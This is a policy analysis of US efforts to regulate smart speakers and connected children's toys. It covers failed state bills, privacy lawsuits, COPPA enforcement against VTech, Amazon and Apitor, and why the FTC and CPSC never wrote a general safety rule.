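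Fewer than 0.03 percent of customers had used the discontinued setting, according to Particle News. Most owners could not have chosen it, because only three Echo models offered it, and only in the United States, so the low figure is not good evidence that hardly anyone cared. The episode shows that a voluntary safeguard offers little protection once it gets in the way of a new product. Amazon needed nobody's permission to remove the setting and gave its users about two weeks' notice.

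### The Illinois and California bills

Illinois senator Cristina Castro filed the Keep Internet Devices Safe Act in February 2019, two months before the Bloomberg report. It would have barred companies from using a device's microphone to listen or collect information until the user had agreed to a written policy, and required reasonable security for whatever they collected. A violation would have counted as consumer fraud, with penalties of up to $50,000. The bill covered far more than speakers, and a later version listed toys, so it was one of the few American proposals that could have set a common rule for the Echo and the talking doll.

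The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon and Google, objected that the bill defined a device too broadly and would encourage frivolous class actions, according to Vice's *Big Tech Lobbying Gutted a Bill That Would Ban Recording You*. On April 10, the day Bloomberg's story appeared, the Illinois Senate adopted an amendment that left enforcement to the attorney general alone. The amendment also replaced the written policy with notices in a consumer agreement and exempted manufacturers that did not turn a microphone on themselves. The amended bill passed the Senate the same day by 39 votes to 14.

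A House committee then approved SB 1719 by 8 votes to 5 in May, but the bill never came to a floor vote and died with the session in January 2021 (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of SB 1719*, 2019). Legislators reintroduced it in each of the next two General Assemblies.

The amended text was weak, but it would have been a binding standard. It would probably have changed little, because companies could have complied by adding a paragraph to the agreement that customers accept during setup. Few customers would have read the paragraph, judging by the parents who set up Hello Barbie.

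California's AB 1395 went further. The April 2019 version prohibited smart speaker makers from storing recordings or sharing them with anyone unless the customer asked in writing for storage. This applied whether or not the customer had used the wake word, so it covered false triggers. The bill's author was Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, and its co-author was Buffy Wicks, a Democrat. Cunningham, a former prosecutor, pointed out in CalMatters (2019) that he had needed a warrant to listen in on a suspect's phone.

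The bill's opponents were the business groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Association and CompTIA. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1395 (Cunningham)* (2019), they called the bill unnecessary because California's new general privacy law already let people delete their data and stop its sale. The committee's staff made much the same point. The opponents also said that speakers stored recordings only after detecting a wake word, and that customers could confirm this by looking at their accounts. The first claim is true only if "detecting" includes false triggers, in which a speaker records although nobody said the wake word. Customers cannot confirm the claim from an account history that omits some of those false triggers.

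Other criticisms of the bill were harder to dismiss. Courtney Jensen of TechNet argued that companies need recordings of false triggers to learn how to prevent them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s AB-1395 Highlights the Challenges of Regulating Voice Recognition* found that the June 2019 version seemed to forbid sharing a transcript with another company even at the user's request, which would have stopped people from ordering a taxi by voice. That version also exempted phones and tablets that ran the same assistants. The think tank preferred a general privacy law that would still make sense after "smart speaker" became an outdated category.

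The bill passed the Assembly in May 2019 by 44 votes to 6, with 30 members not voting. Cunningham later had its Senate Judiciary Committee hearing canceled, and the bill died in that committee in November 2020, according to FastDemocracy's *Information privacy* (2019). When the Assembly committee heard the bill, three weeks after the Bloomberg story, California Civil Liberties Advocacy was the only organization on record in support. Tens of thousands of people had signed petitions against Hello Barbie and Aristotle, single products whose launches campaigners could try to stop, but the bill, which concerned data retention, attracted no comparable campaign.

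Cunningham and Wicks tried again in 2021 with AB 1262, which sought to extend California's 2015 law on televisions with voice recognition to smart speakers. Amazon and the trade groups won several amendments. If a customer refused to share recordings, the company would have to wait one month before asking again, instead of the twelve in an earlier draft. A ban on using recordings for advertising gained an exception for customers who consented, and was later dropped from the speaker provisions. The final text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022), still required consent before a company could keep recordings or share them beyond what was needed to carry out a request. After a false trigger, the company could keep at most the first 15 seconds, and could use them mainly to improve voice recognition. Only public prosecutors could seek the penalty of up to $2,500 for each device sold in violation.

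The Senate passed the bill 36–0 and the Assembly 80–0 on August 31, 2022, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1262* (2021). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He said the extra step of opting in could confuse customers, and the limits could hold back better voice recognition and devices for people with disabilities. This account comes from *Governor Completes Action on Priority Business Bills* in CalChamber Alert, a newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill. The second reason seems somewhat overstated, since the final text let companies use clips from false triggers for improvement without asking, and other recordings with consent. Both votes had cleared the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature let the veto stand.

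The stronger vote came three years after the scandal, so politicians did not simply lose interest when the public did. The bill, AB 1262, failed because the governor accepted the industry's arguments and vetoed it, and he faced little public pressure to sign. Even if he had signed it, Amazon could still have dropped local processing in 2025, because the bill limited how long a company could keep audio and whom it could share it with, but did not stop a speaker from sending audio to the company.

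### The lawsuits

Private lawsuits continued after the bills failed. Users sued Apple and Google in the summer of 2019, after the reports of human review. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in December 2024, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026 while denying wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The Google plaintiffs said that the assistant recorded them after false triggers and that they received targeted ads as a result.

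Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported that a federal judge gave the Google deal preliminary approval in March 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for October 1. Shopifreaks' *Google agrees to a $68M settlement over claims its Assistant recorded users* (2026) estimated that buyers would receive $18 to $56 per device, and people with only a privacy claim $2 to $10. The class includes people who bought a device as early as May 2016, so some of them will have waited a decade for payment.

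Amazon has not settled *Garner v. Amazon*, which accuses the company of recording private conversations without consent and letting people review them. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik allowed registered Alexa users, but not unregistered ones, to sue as a class (Curley, *Some Class Certs. Granted In Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit*, 2025). Amazon asked an appeals court to review that decision. In 2026 Lasnik narrowed the case significantly because he found that Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental recording (Top Class Actions, 2026). The plaintiffs asked him in April to restore their class claim under consumer protection law, and Amazon opposed the request in May (Law360, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, 2026).

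Lasnik's reasoning shows that suing over deception has limits, because a company can reduce its legal risk by warning customers that its speaker sometimes records by mistake, without making those mistakes any rarer. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a federal case over children's Alexa recordings, but that settlement, like Apple's and Google's, set no rule for other companies.

### Did owners accept the trade?

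The growth in ownership suggests that many people heard about the scandals and decided that music, timers and weather reports were worth the risk. If so, lawmakers had little reason to overrule them. Owners may instead have disliked the terms but had no practical way to change them.

For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker owners, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-owners. Many of the non-owners saw no use for a speaker or did not trust the companies. The owners expressed few privacy concerns, but their explanations often showed that they did not fully understand the risks, and some sounded resigned. Owners rarely used the privacy controls, which did not fit their needs well.

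*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about actual recordings from their own accounts. Almost half did not know that the companies stored recordings permanently and that users could review them. Only a quarter had looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any. Most did not find their own clips especially sensitive. They were more protective of recordings of children and guests, and strongly opposed the use of their data for advertising or by other companies.

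Neither sample represents the whole country, and both studies came before the worst of the 2019 publicity. A survey by the children's media group Common Sense, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, found similar attitudes. More than nine in ten parents of young children said it was important to control the information companies collected about their families, and a third wanted to limit what these devices collected but did not know how.

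Owners' acceptance therefore seems real but limited. They were willing to let a company hear a request for a song, which probably explains why so few of them complained to a legislator. But many did not know that recordings were stored permanently, so they had not meaningfully agreed to it. Visitors had even less say, because AB 1262 excluded people recorded incidentally from its definition of "user", and a guest would therefore have had no right to be asked.

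## What has enforcement of the US children's privacy law achieved?

California's vetoed bill would have made companies ask permission before keeping what a smart speaker picked up. Federal law has required something similar for children under 13 since 2000, because of an earlier backlash. In the mid-1990s, companies' websites asked children for names, email addresses and opinions about products, often in exchange for games or prizes. The Center for Media Education, a small Washington advocacy group, attacked the practice in its 1996 report *Web of Deception* and asked the FTC to investigate KidsCom, one of the sites. FTC staff responded in July 1997 with a public letter explaining what such sites should do, but the agency brought no case.

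In March 1998, FTC staff looked at 212 children's websites and found that 89 percent collected personal information from children, while fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. The agency took these figures to Congress in June and asked for a law, and Congress passed COPPA in October.

The campaign produced a binding standard in about two and a half years, and COPPA has remained in force through five changes of party in the White House. It is a clear exception to the claim that backlashes over consumer technology leave no lasting rules. It also shaped later backlashes. Campaigners against talking dolls already had a children's privacy law, so much of what they asked for was enforcement.

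### How the law works

COPPA applies to any company that runs a website, app or other online service directed to children under 13, such as a toy's companion app. It applies to a general-audience service only when the company actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child. The maker of an ordinary smart speaker may therefore fall outside COPPA even if the speaker picks up a seven-year-old's voice every day. If her parents create a child's profile on the speaker, the company knows that it is recording a child, and COPPA applies.

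The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the latest amendments and summarizes companies' duties under the law. Before collecting a child's data, a company must notify parents directly, post a notice online and get verifiable parental consent. Parents can later review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company may not require a child to give more data than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. It must keep the data secure and may hold it only as long as needed for the original purpose.

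It is hard to tell a parent from a child pretending to be one. The Cayla app asked the user to accept its terms and solve a simple addition problem. Internet and Technology Law points out that a child could do this. The 2025 amendments let a company get a parent's permission by text message if it takes a further step, such as sending a confirming text. A company that discloses children's data to others cannot use this method, because the FTC thinks a child can impersonate a parent more easily by text than by most other approved methods.

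COPPA also leaves some supervision to private bodies. An industry group can write its own guidelines, and if the FTC approves them, the group can certify companies that follow them. The FTC calls this a "safe harbor". Hello Barbie carried the seal of one approved program, kidSAFE. The 2025 amendments tightened what these programs must assess, disclose and report each year.

### Stretching the rule to cover voices

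The original rule protected data such as a child's name, address and social security number. In 2013 the FTC added photographs, videos and audio files containing a child's image or voice, reasoning that someone could use them to contact a specific child. COPPA therefore already covered dolls that recorded children's voices when Hello Barbie went on sale two years later.

In June 2017, about six months after campaigners complained about the Cayla doll, the FTC updated its guidance to companies to name connected toys and voice-activated devices, such as the Amazon Echo, among the products that COPPA covers. The update reminded toy makers of an existing duty but created no new one. The outcry over dolls led to no new federal rule, perhaps partly because the FTC could reply that a rule on recording children already existed.

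Read strictly, the 2013 amendment had the awkward side effect of requiring a parent's permission before a child could ask a device for a song. Companies asked for an exemption where they turned speech into text and deleted the recording almost at once. In October 2017, the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* rejected their legal argument but gave them most of what they wanted. The agency reasoned that a company collects a recording the moment it receives it, however quickly it deletes the file. But it also reasoned that young children who cannot write and people with disabilities may need spoken commands, and that a recording that exists for a few seconds is unlikely to help anyone contact a child.

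The FTC promised not to act against a company that used a child's voice only to replace typed words and then immediately deleted the recording. The company still had to disclose the practice in its privacy policy. It could not ask the child to speak personal details such as a name, and it could not use the recording for anything else, including profiling the child or recognizing the child by voice.

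The 2025 amendments wrote this exception into the rule. A company needs no parental consent to collect an audio file of a child's voice if it collects no other personal information, uses the file only to answer the child's specific request, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately afterward. A later commission could have withdrawn the 2017 promise with another statement, but removing the exception from the rule would take a formal amendment. kidSAFE wanted the exception to include other biometric data, such as a photo of a child's face that a company turns into a cartoon, but the FTC did not think it had enough evidence to extend it.

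A device that fetches a song can easily meet these conditions. An AI toy that remembers a child's name and what they talked about yesterday probably cannot, because it keeps personal information beyond a brief voice recording, so its maker would still need a parent's permission. According to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, a company also needs separate permission to disclose children's data for training AI, because the FTC does not consider such training integral to the service.

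The amendments took almost seven years. The FTC opened its review in July 2019, asking specifically about voice-enabled devices, and received more than 175,000 comments. It proposed changes in January 2024 and approved them on January 16, 2025, four days before Donald Trump took office and froze unpublished rules. The FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then reviewed the amendments, and the agency approved them again (National Law Review, 2025). Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. The amendments' survival is good evidence of durability, because the incoming administration could easily have dropped them but chose to publish them.

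### The limits of a privacy law

COPPA would not have stopped Kumma from talking about matches, and during the same review the FTC found that it would be hard to extend the law to cover how a product behaves. One exception in COPPA lets a company collect contact details without prior consent so that it can respond more than once to a child's request. In 2024 the FTC proposed barring companies from using this exception to "encourage or prompt use" of a service, for instance with push notifications that draw a child back to an app.

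Most commenters opposed this proposal. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that it contradicted COPPA, because Congress had instructed the FTC to permit repeated responses to a child. Several industry groups said that restricting such messages would violate the First Amendment. The FTC found some of these objections persuasive and dropped the proposal, but said it was still "deeply concerned" about techniques that prolong children's time online. It had also asked for comments on other ways of holding children's attention, and one nonprofit suggested covering AI chatbots. The agency declined to act on any suggestions, which it considered too few and too general.

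A rule about what a doll may say would probably face the same objections in a stronger form, because it has no connection to data, while a limit on notifications at least relates to the use of a child's contact details. Congress would have to write a different law to regulate what dolls say.

The FTC can act indirectly under its general power over deception if a company makes false claims about its product. Loeb & Loeb (2026) point to a New Mexico case over social media addiction, which challenged an online company's advertising under the state's unfair competition laws, and suggest that the FTC could make similar arguments. These might work against a toy maker that advertised its bear as safe for children, but would be harder to make against one that promised nothing about the bear's conversation. In September 2025 the agency also ordered seven AI companies to explain how they test and monitor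 the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. That inquiry can inform a later rule or case but does not restrict any product.

### Three cases against device makers

VTech settled in January 2018, a little over two years after its breach. According to the FTC, the Kid Connect app had about 638,000 children's accounts, and VTech's wider platform held accounts for nearly 3 million children. The order imposed a $650,000 penalty and 20 years of audits, and permanently barred VTech from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices.

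The case over Amazon's Alexa took longer. In May 2019, a year after the children's edition of the Echo Dot went on sale, advocacy groups complained to the FTC that the product violated COPPA. Amazon told The Intercept (2019) that the product complied. The FTC first formally demanded information from the company in July 2019, but the government did not file its case and a settlement until May 31, 2023.

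The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) centers on how long Amazon kept what children said. Amazon stored recordings permanently by default, even those of children who had not used the speaker for years. It said it kept them to answer commands, let parents review old recordings and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a command takes a few seconds and that the other purposes did not require indefinite storage. Until mid-2019 Amazon also kept the written transcript after a parent deleted a recording, although the text disappeared from the parent's screen. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it.

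Amazon paid $25 million. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) requires it to delete the personal information in any child's profile that has gone unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it, and to honor parents' deletion requests in full. If a child keeps using Alexa, the order sets no fixed limit on how long Amazon may keep the child's information, so only COPPA's general standard of reasonable necessity applies. Amazon disputed the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law.

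The order also restricted machine learning less than the government's publicity suggested. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA did not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms," the FTC reported. The order stops Amazon from using deleted data to build or improve products. But Amazon may keep using any model it built before the deletion, so it kept much of the benefit of the recordings. The order also requires a 20-year privacy program, which covers location data from the Alexa app but not children's voices.

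The third company, Apitor, sells toy robots for children aged 6 to 14, who program them through a phone app. The app contained a software development kit, a package of ready-made code from another firm, that could send notifications and track usage. On Android phones, the kit also collected children's precise locations and sent them to its Chinese supplier's servers. Apitor claimed in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA, while the supplier's policy mentioned location tracking, as the FTC noted in advice to other businesses. The government announced the case and the settlement together in early September 2025, and the Justice Department (2025) reported the court's order by the end of the month.

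The court suspended Apitor's penalty because the company could not pay. According to Alston & Bird's *Flurry of FTC Activity Shows Enforcement Emphasis on Youth Protection* (2025), Apitor's obligations under the order include reporting on its compliance after one year and keeping records for ten years. The law firm adds that the order does not require an independent auditor, which the FTC often demanded in earlier settlements.

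| Company | From breach or complaint to settlement | Penalty | Penalty per child | Continuing oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTech | November 2015 to January 2018 | $650,000 | About $1.02 per Kid Connect account | Independent audits for 20 years |
| Amazon (Alexa) | May 2019 to May 2023 | $25 million | About $31 per child's profile | Privacy program for 20 years, for app location data only |
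| Apitor | No earlier public complaint; settled September 2025 | $500,000, suspended | Nothing paid | Record keeping for 10 years, no outside auditor |

The FTC does not appear to have announced a similar case against a toy or speaker company in 2026. It also never brought a public case over Cayla or CloudPets, so the three settlements cover a small part of what campaigners and journalists had brought to its attention.

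### What a violation costs

Amazon paid $25 million in the Alexa case. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so the company paid at most about $31 per child, less than half the price of the children's Echo Dot, which cost about $70.

The legal maximum in 2023 was $50,120 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You “$50,120 Per Violation”?* (2023). If every profile counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $40 billion. Amazon paid $25 million, which is roughly 0.06 percent of that amount and equals the maximum penalty for about 499 violations.

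Amazon's business is a better guide to the right penalty than the statutory maximum of $40 billion, which no court would have ordered it to pay. Judges have to weigh a company's culpability, history and ability to pay, and a settlement saves the government the risk of losing. The complaint put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the $25 million penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue. The complaint also called children's recordings "a valuable data bank" for teaching Alexa to understand children, since they speak differently from adults. Nobody outside Amazon knows what that data was worth, but a company of its size could easily treat $25 million as a cost of development.

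VTech's penalty looks even smaller, at about a dollar for each Kid Connect account. The Register's *VTech hack fallout* (2018) counted all the children on the platform and put it at 22 cents each. Apitor's case illustrates a different weakness, which is that raising the maximum penalty does not deter a small firm that cannot pay the existing one. In any case, the maximum did not rise in 2026. A notice from the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explains that federal agencies made no inflation adjustment that year, and the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) still listed the maximum as $53,088 in July 2026.

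A company deciding whether to comply also has to consider how likely the FTC is to take action against it. The FTC's list of its children's privacy work has 223 entries, including press releases and workshops, and only about a third of the most recent entries are cases against companies. If the older entries are similar, the FTC has brought at most about 70 cases since 2000, or fewer than three a year. This is a rough estimate, but there are thousands of children's apps, so most companies that break the rule will probably never hear from the FTC. The pace is also uneven. According to the IAPP, the FTC announced no privacy settlement of any kind between January and September 2025, and then announced three in one week.

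### Do companies comply?

The best-known measurement of compliance with COPPA, *“Won't Somebody Think of the Children?”* (Reyes et al., 2018), found that a majority of 5,855 popular free Android apps for children potentially violated the law. The researchers ran the apps on phones that recorded what data each app sent and to whom, while a program tapped the screens at random in place of a child. Random taps cannot amount to verifiable parental consent, so an app that sent out personal information during the test had probably not obtained permission first.

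The main cause was code from outside firms, the kind that later got Apitor into trouble. Many of these packages had settings to turn off tracking for children, but most developers did not use them or configured them incorrectly. About 19 percent of the apps sent personal information through packages whose own terms prohibited their use in children's apps. Certification did not seem to help much, since potential violations were also common among apps that safe harbor programs had approved.

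These were potential violations, because researchers cannot settle every legal question by watching an app's traffic. The study covered free apps, which depend on advertising more than a $70 toy does. Still, the FTC had been enforcing COPPA for 18 years by then, and most of the apps tested apparently did not meet the law's basic requirement.

No equally large recent study of toys shows whether compliance has improved. The evidence from individual products is discouraging. Apitor's fault in 2025 was the same one that Reyes and colleagues had found across the market seven years earlier. Two months after companies had to comply with the amended rule, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported similar concerns about the apps that accompany AI toys.

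Compliance with COPPA has been a bigger problem than its content. Apthorpe and colleagues (2019) asked 195 parents how acceptable they found various ways a connected toy might collect and share a child's data. The parents tended to accept practices the law allows, such as sharing data with a parent's consent, and to object to those it forbids. Their views also varied with the toy and the type of information, which a single rule cannot fully reflect.

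### Do the settlements add up?

Defenders of the FTC's approach argue that each settlement teaches other companies what the law means. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog made the best-known version of this argument in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Courts had reviewed few of the agency's privacy cases, but lawyers studied its settlements and advised clients to follow them, much as they would study judges' rulings.

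YouTube's history fits this account. In 2019 a settlement with the FTC required the site to let creators label videos as made for children. The agency's chairman warned creators at the time that it would check whether they used the labels properly. Six years later, Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to label some of its videos, which let YouTube collect data from the children watching. The IAPP treats the Disney case as proof that the agency meant its warning. Lawyers responded to the Apitor case with advice about checking other firms' code. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children’s Privacy Actions*, the agency's five actions in this period each involved a different kind of service, including toys and chatbot companions.

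Enforcement cases can also lead to rules that bind every company the law covers. In the Alexa case, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law," according to EPIC. Two years later, the amended rule required companies to get separate consent before disclosing children's data to train AI. The FTC says it based the amendments partly on its enforcement experience, so the cases probably contributed to this general standard, though they were not the only influence.

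Critics can accept all this and still object that the penalties are too small. A clear rule does little good if breaking it rarely costs even a dollar a child. The Alexa case offers some evidence on both sides. Amazon introduced automatic deletion in September 2019, two months after the FTC's first demand and nearly four years before it paid anything, which suggests that an investigation can change a company's conduct without a large penalty. But Amazon was also facing the scandal over human reviewers that summer, which may have contributed to the change. Amazon also left permanent storage as the default, which was the practice the government objected to most.

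Enforcement has clarified the law more than it has deterred companies from breaking it. A toy maker's duties are now fairly clear, including its responsibility for outside code and old recordings. Large companies that already employ privacy lawyers will probably learn from these cases, but a small toy maker with no American office has less reason to read them, and Apitor's suspended penalty gives it little added reason to fear enforcement.

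A larger case in 2026 showed that penalties can rise and that consent orders are less secure than they look. The Justice Department (2026) announced in August that TikTok would pay $400 million to settle a COPPA lawsuit, one of the largest recoveries under the law. But $100 million of this depended on a court canceling an earlier consent order against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. The department pointed to changes in TikTok's ownership and privacy practices since it sued in 2024. A federal judge rejected the deal on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The government had been willing to give up a seven-year-old order to settle with the company bound by that order, which it could not have done with COPPA itself.

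## Why did US agencies not write a general safety standard?

The FTC and the CPSC can both write binding rules without a new statute, but neither wrote a general one for connected toys or smart speakers. Four explanations are plausible: neither agency was clearly responsible for the problem, the FTC's rulemaking procedure is too slow, the agencies lacked staff and political support, or American law leaves such questions to parents.

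### A gap between two agencies

The CPSC handles injuries and the FTC handles data. The FTC could therefore act when listening devices collected data without permission or had weak security, but neither agency took responsibility for what a toy says to a child.

The CPSC was interested only in security failures that could hurt somebody. Security specialists usually want data to stay secret, unaltered and available when needed, but the CPSC staff left secrecy out of the working definition of data security in their 2019 report because it would not typically fall within the agency's mandate. The agency's concern therefore extended to a hacker tampering with the software in a connected heater, but not to one copying voice messages from CloudPets.

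Few outsiders pressed the CPSC to go further. Thirteen organizations testified at its May 2018 hearing on connected products, and most commenters wanted voluntary standards, arguing that the technology was young and regulation could stifle innovation. One pointed out that the main American toy safety standard did not identify any physical hazards from an internet connection. The staff added that Congress had so far shown little recognition of the agency's role in cybersecurity.

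Critics replied that the CPSC had chosen this boundary. According to EPIC (2018), campaigners had written to the agency about the Google Home Mini smart speaker in October 2017. In May 2018, EPIC told the agency that ignoring the dangers of connected devices would mean ignoring its mandate from Congress. *Comments of the Staff of the Federal Trade Commission* (2018) also warned that poor security can threaten people's safety as well as their privacy, and described an attack that left apartment residents in Finland without central heating in winter. But the FTC's staff took no position on whether the CPSC should write rules. They suggested that if the CPSC required certification, it should consider making manufacturers state publicly which standards they followed, so that the FTC could act against any that lied.

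The FTC's authority extends beyond data. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004), written while Beales ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes two cases from the 1970s. In one, a rice commercial showed a young child cooking at a stove without an adult. In the other, a doll commercial showed a girl of six or seven using an electric hairdryer next to a sink full of water. The FTC challenged both commercials as unfair because of the danger to children. Both companies settled, so no court tested the theory, but a toy that tells a child how to light a match seems at least as strong a case.

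The gap therefore existed for upsetting or sexual talk and was smaller for dangerous advice. It cannot explain the lack of a general rule on security, because the FTC was already bringing security cases under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

### How the FTC writes a rule

Most federal agencies write a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting written comments and then publishing a final version with their reasons. When the FTC relies on its general power, it must follow a much longer procedure, which Congress set in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and lengthened in 1980.

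*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) describes the steps the FTC must follow to issue a rule. The FTC first publishes an advance notice of the problem and possible remedies, and sends it to committees in Congress. It then publishes the exact text of the rule with a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. Anyone can demand an oral hearing before an independent officer, where affected parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. The officer then recommends a decision to the commissioners. The final rule needs a second economic analysis and a statement of how common the regulated practice is and why it is unfair or deceptive. If someone sues, the court decides whether substantial evidence supports the rule, rather than applying the usual test of whether the agency acted arbitrarily.

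Seven rules written this way took an average of 5.57 years from proposal to publication. Six other proposals, on subjects such as hearing aids and health spas, lasted more than eight years on average and never became rules. The original COPPA rule took 190 days, because Congress had let the FTC use the ordinary procedure. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the ordinary procedure is, since Congress had already decided that companies must get a parent's consent and the FTC only had to work out the details.

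Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, argues that politics caused most of the delay. He points out that the FTC finished a rule on home insulation in 21 months under Michael Pertschuk, a chairman who championed consumers. A rule on consumer credit took almost nine years and came out under James Miller, who wanted less regulation.

Lubbers's figures give this argument some support. The three rules that the FTC finished before the 1980 changes took about 2.8 years on average, roughly as long as the ten surviving rules that predate the Magnuson-Moss procedure. The four later ones averaged 7.6 years, but three of them dated from 1975 or 1976 and so had already been pending for years by 1980. Courts also set aside one of the faster rules, on vocational schools, and sent back all but one section of another, on eyeglasses.

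The procedure can still defeat a rule that the commissioners want. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made companies offer an easy way to end a subscription. According to Fenwick's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-To-Cancel Rule* (2025), an administrative law judge had found that the rule's annual effect on the economy would exceed $100 million, but the FTC went ahead without the preliminary analysis that the law requires for a rule of that size. The court said it did not endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices, but it called the procedural mistakes "fatal", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025).

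That rule would have been politically fragile anyway. The FTC had adopted it by three votes to two, and Andrew Ferguson, who voted no, was chairman by the time the court struck it down, according to Mondaq's *Follow the Rules to Make the Rules*. But the court struck it down over a missing document, not for political reasons. Walters's account does not easily explain this case, since a majority wanted the rule and wrote it.

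### KidVid

In its most famous attempt to use this procedure, the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children in April 1978. The proceeding became known as KidVid. Three advocacy groups had asked for action, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had urged it because sugary foods harmed children's teeth.

*Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006), written by the official who ran the proceeding, describes three main parts of the FTC's proposal. The FTC would ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. For older children, it would ban commercials for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth. Advertisers of other sugary products would have to pay for health or nutrition messages.

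*The Washington Post*, which usually supported an active FTC, called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". The insult stuck, and Pertschuk (1981) later titled a lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*. Cereal, candy and toy makers, broadcasters and farmers all opposed the plan. Cigarette companies, which the proposal did not cover, joined them because they expected to be regulated next. Westen says the opponents raised $16 million, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget, while Walters puts the campaign at $30 million. Westen came to think the staff should have pursued one remedy at a time, because combining them had united every possible opponent.

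Congress then let the FTC's funding lapse in May 1980, and the agency briefly shut down. A law passed that month barred the FTC from using unfairness, the legal theory behind much of the proposal, as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. The law also let Congress veto the agency's rules, a power the courts later struck down. According to Riegel's *The FTC in the 1980's* (1981), Congress also cut the agency's authority over product standards and certification programs, which are common tools for making products safer. The FTC abandoned KidVid in 1981.

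The FTC's proposal to restrict television advertising to children failed partly because of lobbying, but also because the staff could not find a workable rule. They concluded that children of six and under could not understand what commercials were for, but only one program, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience in which half the viewers were that young. To reach Saturday morning cartoons, the FTC would have had to cover any program whose audience was about 19 percent young children, which meant banning advertisements that mostly older people saw. Harmful foods were also hard to define, because potato chips and dried fruit were worse for teeth than many candies.

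As late as 2004, Beales called KidVid "toxic to the Commission as an institution" and used it to argue against restricting food advertising. According to Walters, serious discussion of entirely new rules under the general power remained taboo until Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter raised it in 2019. The complaints about Hello Barbie, Cayla and CloudPets all came before then, so the taboo may help explain why they did not lead to a general safety standard.

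The FTC had nearly been destroyed over an earlier restriction on advertising to children, but it still imposed a similar one when Congress asked it to regulate business with children. In the early 1990s, television commercials featuring Santa Claus and Popeye urged children to call telephone numbers that typically charged their parents $2 for the first minute. Congress passed a law in 1992, and the FTC issued its rule 152 days after proposing it. The rule bans advertising such numbers to children under 12, except for educational services. Beales counts it among the FTC's successes.

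KidVid also does not explain why the FTC was slow to update COPPA. The ordinary procedure applied to that update, and most of the delay came before the agency had proposed any changes.

### Staff and politics

The FTC had far fewer people to write rules by the late 1980s than in the mid-1970s. Its staff spent 89 work-years on rulemaking in 1976, 25 in 1982 and 12 in 1988, according to Walters. The number of officers who presided over hearings fell from nine to one. Ronald Reagan's advisers had called for this change before he took office, and they noted that most of their plan needed no new law. Miller, who wrote their report on the FTC, became the agency's chairman in 1981.

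The FTC's reluctance to make rules outlasted Reagan. Under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, the agency repealed six of its general rules in seven months. Successive chairmen came to see its job as enforcing law more than writing it. The reluctance lasted through several changes of governing party, and no federal rule on listening devices has been in force for that long.

These staffing figures end 27 years before Hello Barbie, so they are weak evidence about the 2010s. The FTC also had enough staff to do some work on connected devices in that decade. By mid-2018 it had held workshops on drones, smart televisions and connected cars, run a public contest for a tool to find insecure devices in the home, and brought cases over insecure cameras and routers. A shortage of staff may have limited this work, but the agency also chose to focus on advice and individual cases.

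Support for rules grew later. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering money for consumers in ordinary cases, which made rules more valuable because companies that break them face penalties. That year the agency simplified its own procedures, and the House of Representatives voted to give it $500 million over eight years for a new privacy bureau, but the bureau never got the money. Even after the changes, Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process* still described the procedure as difficult.

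The events of 2025 and 2026, including the CPSC's months without a quorum and the ruling that let presidents dismiss commissioners, came too late to explain why no rule followed the doll scandals.

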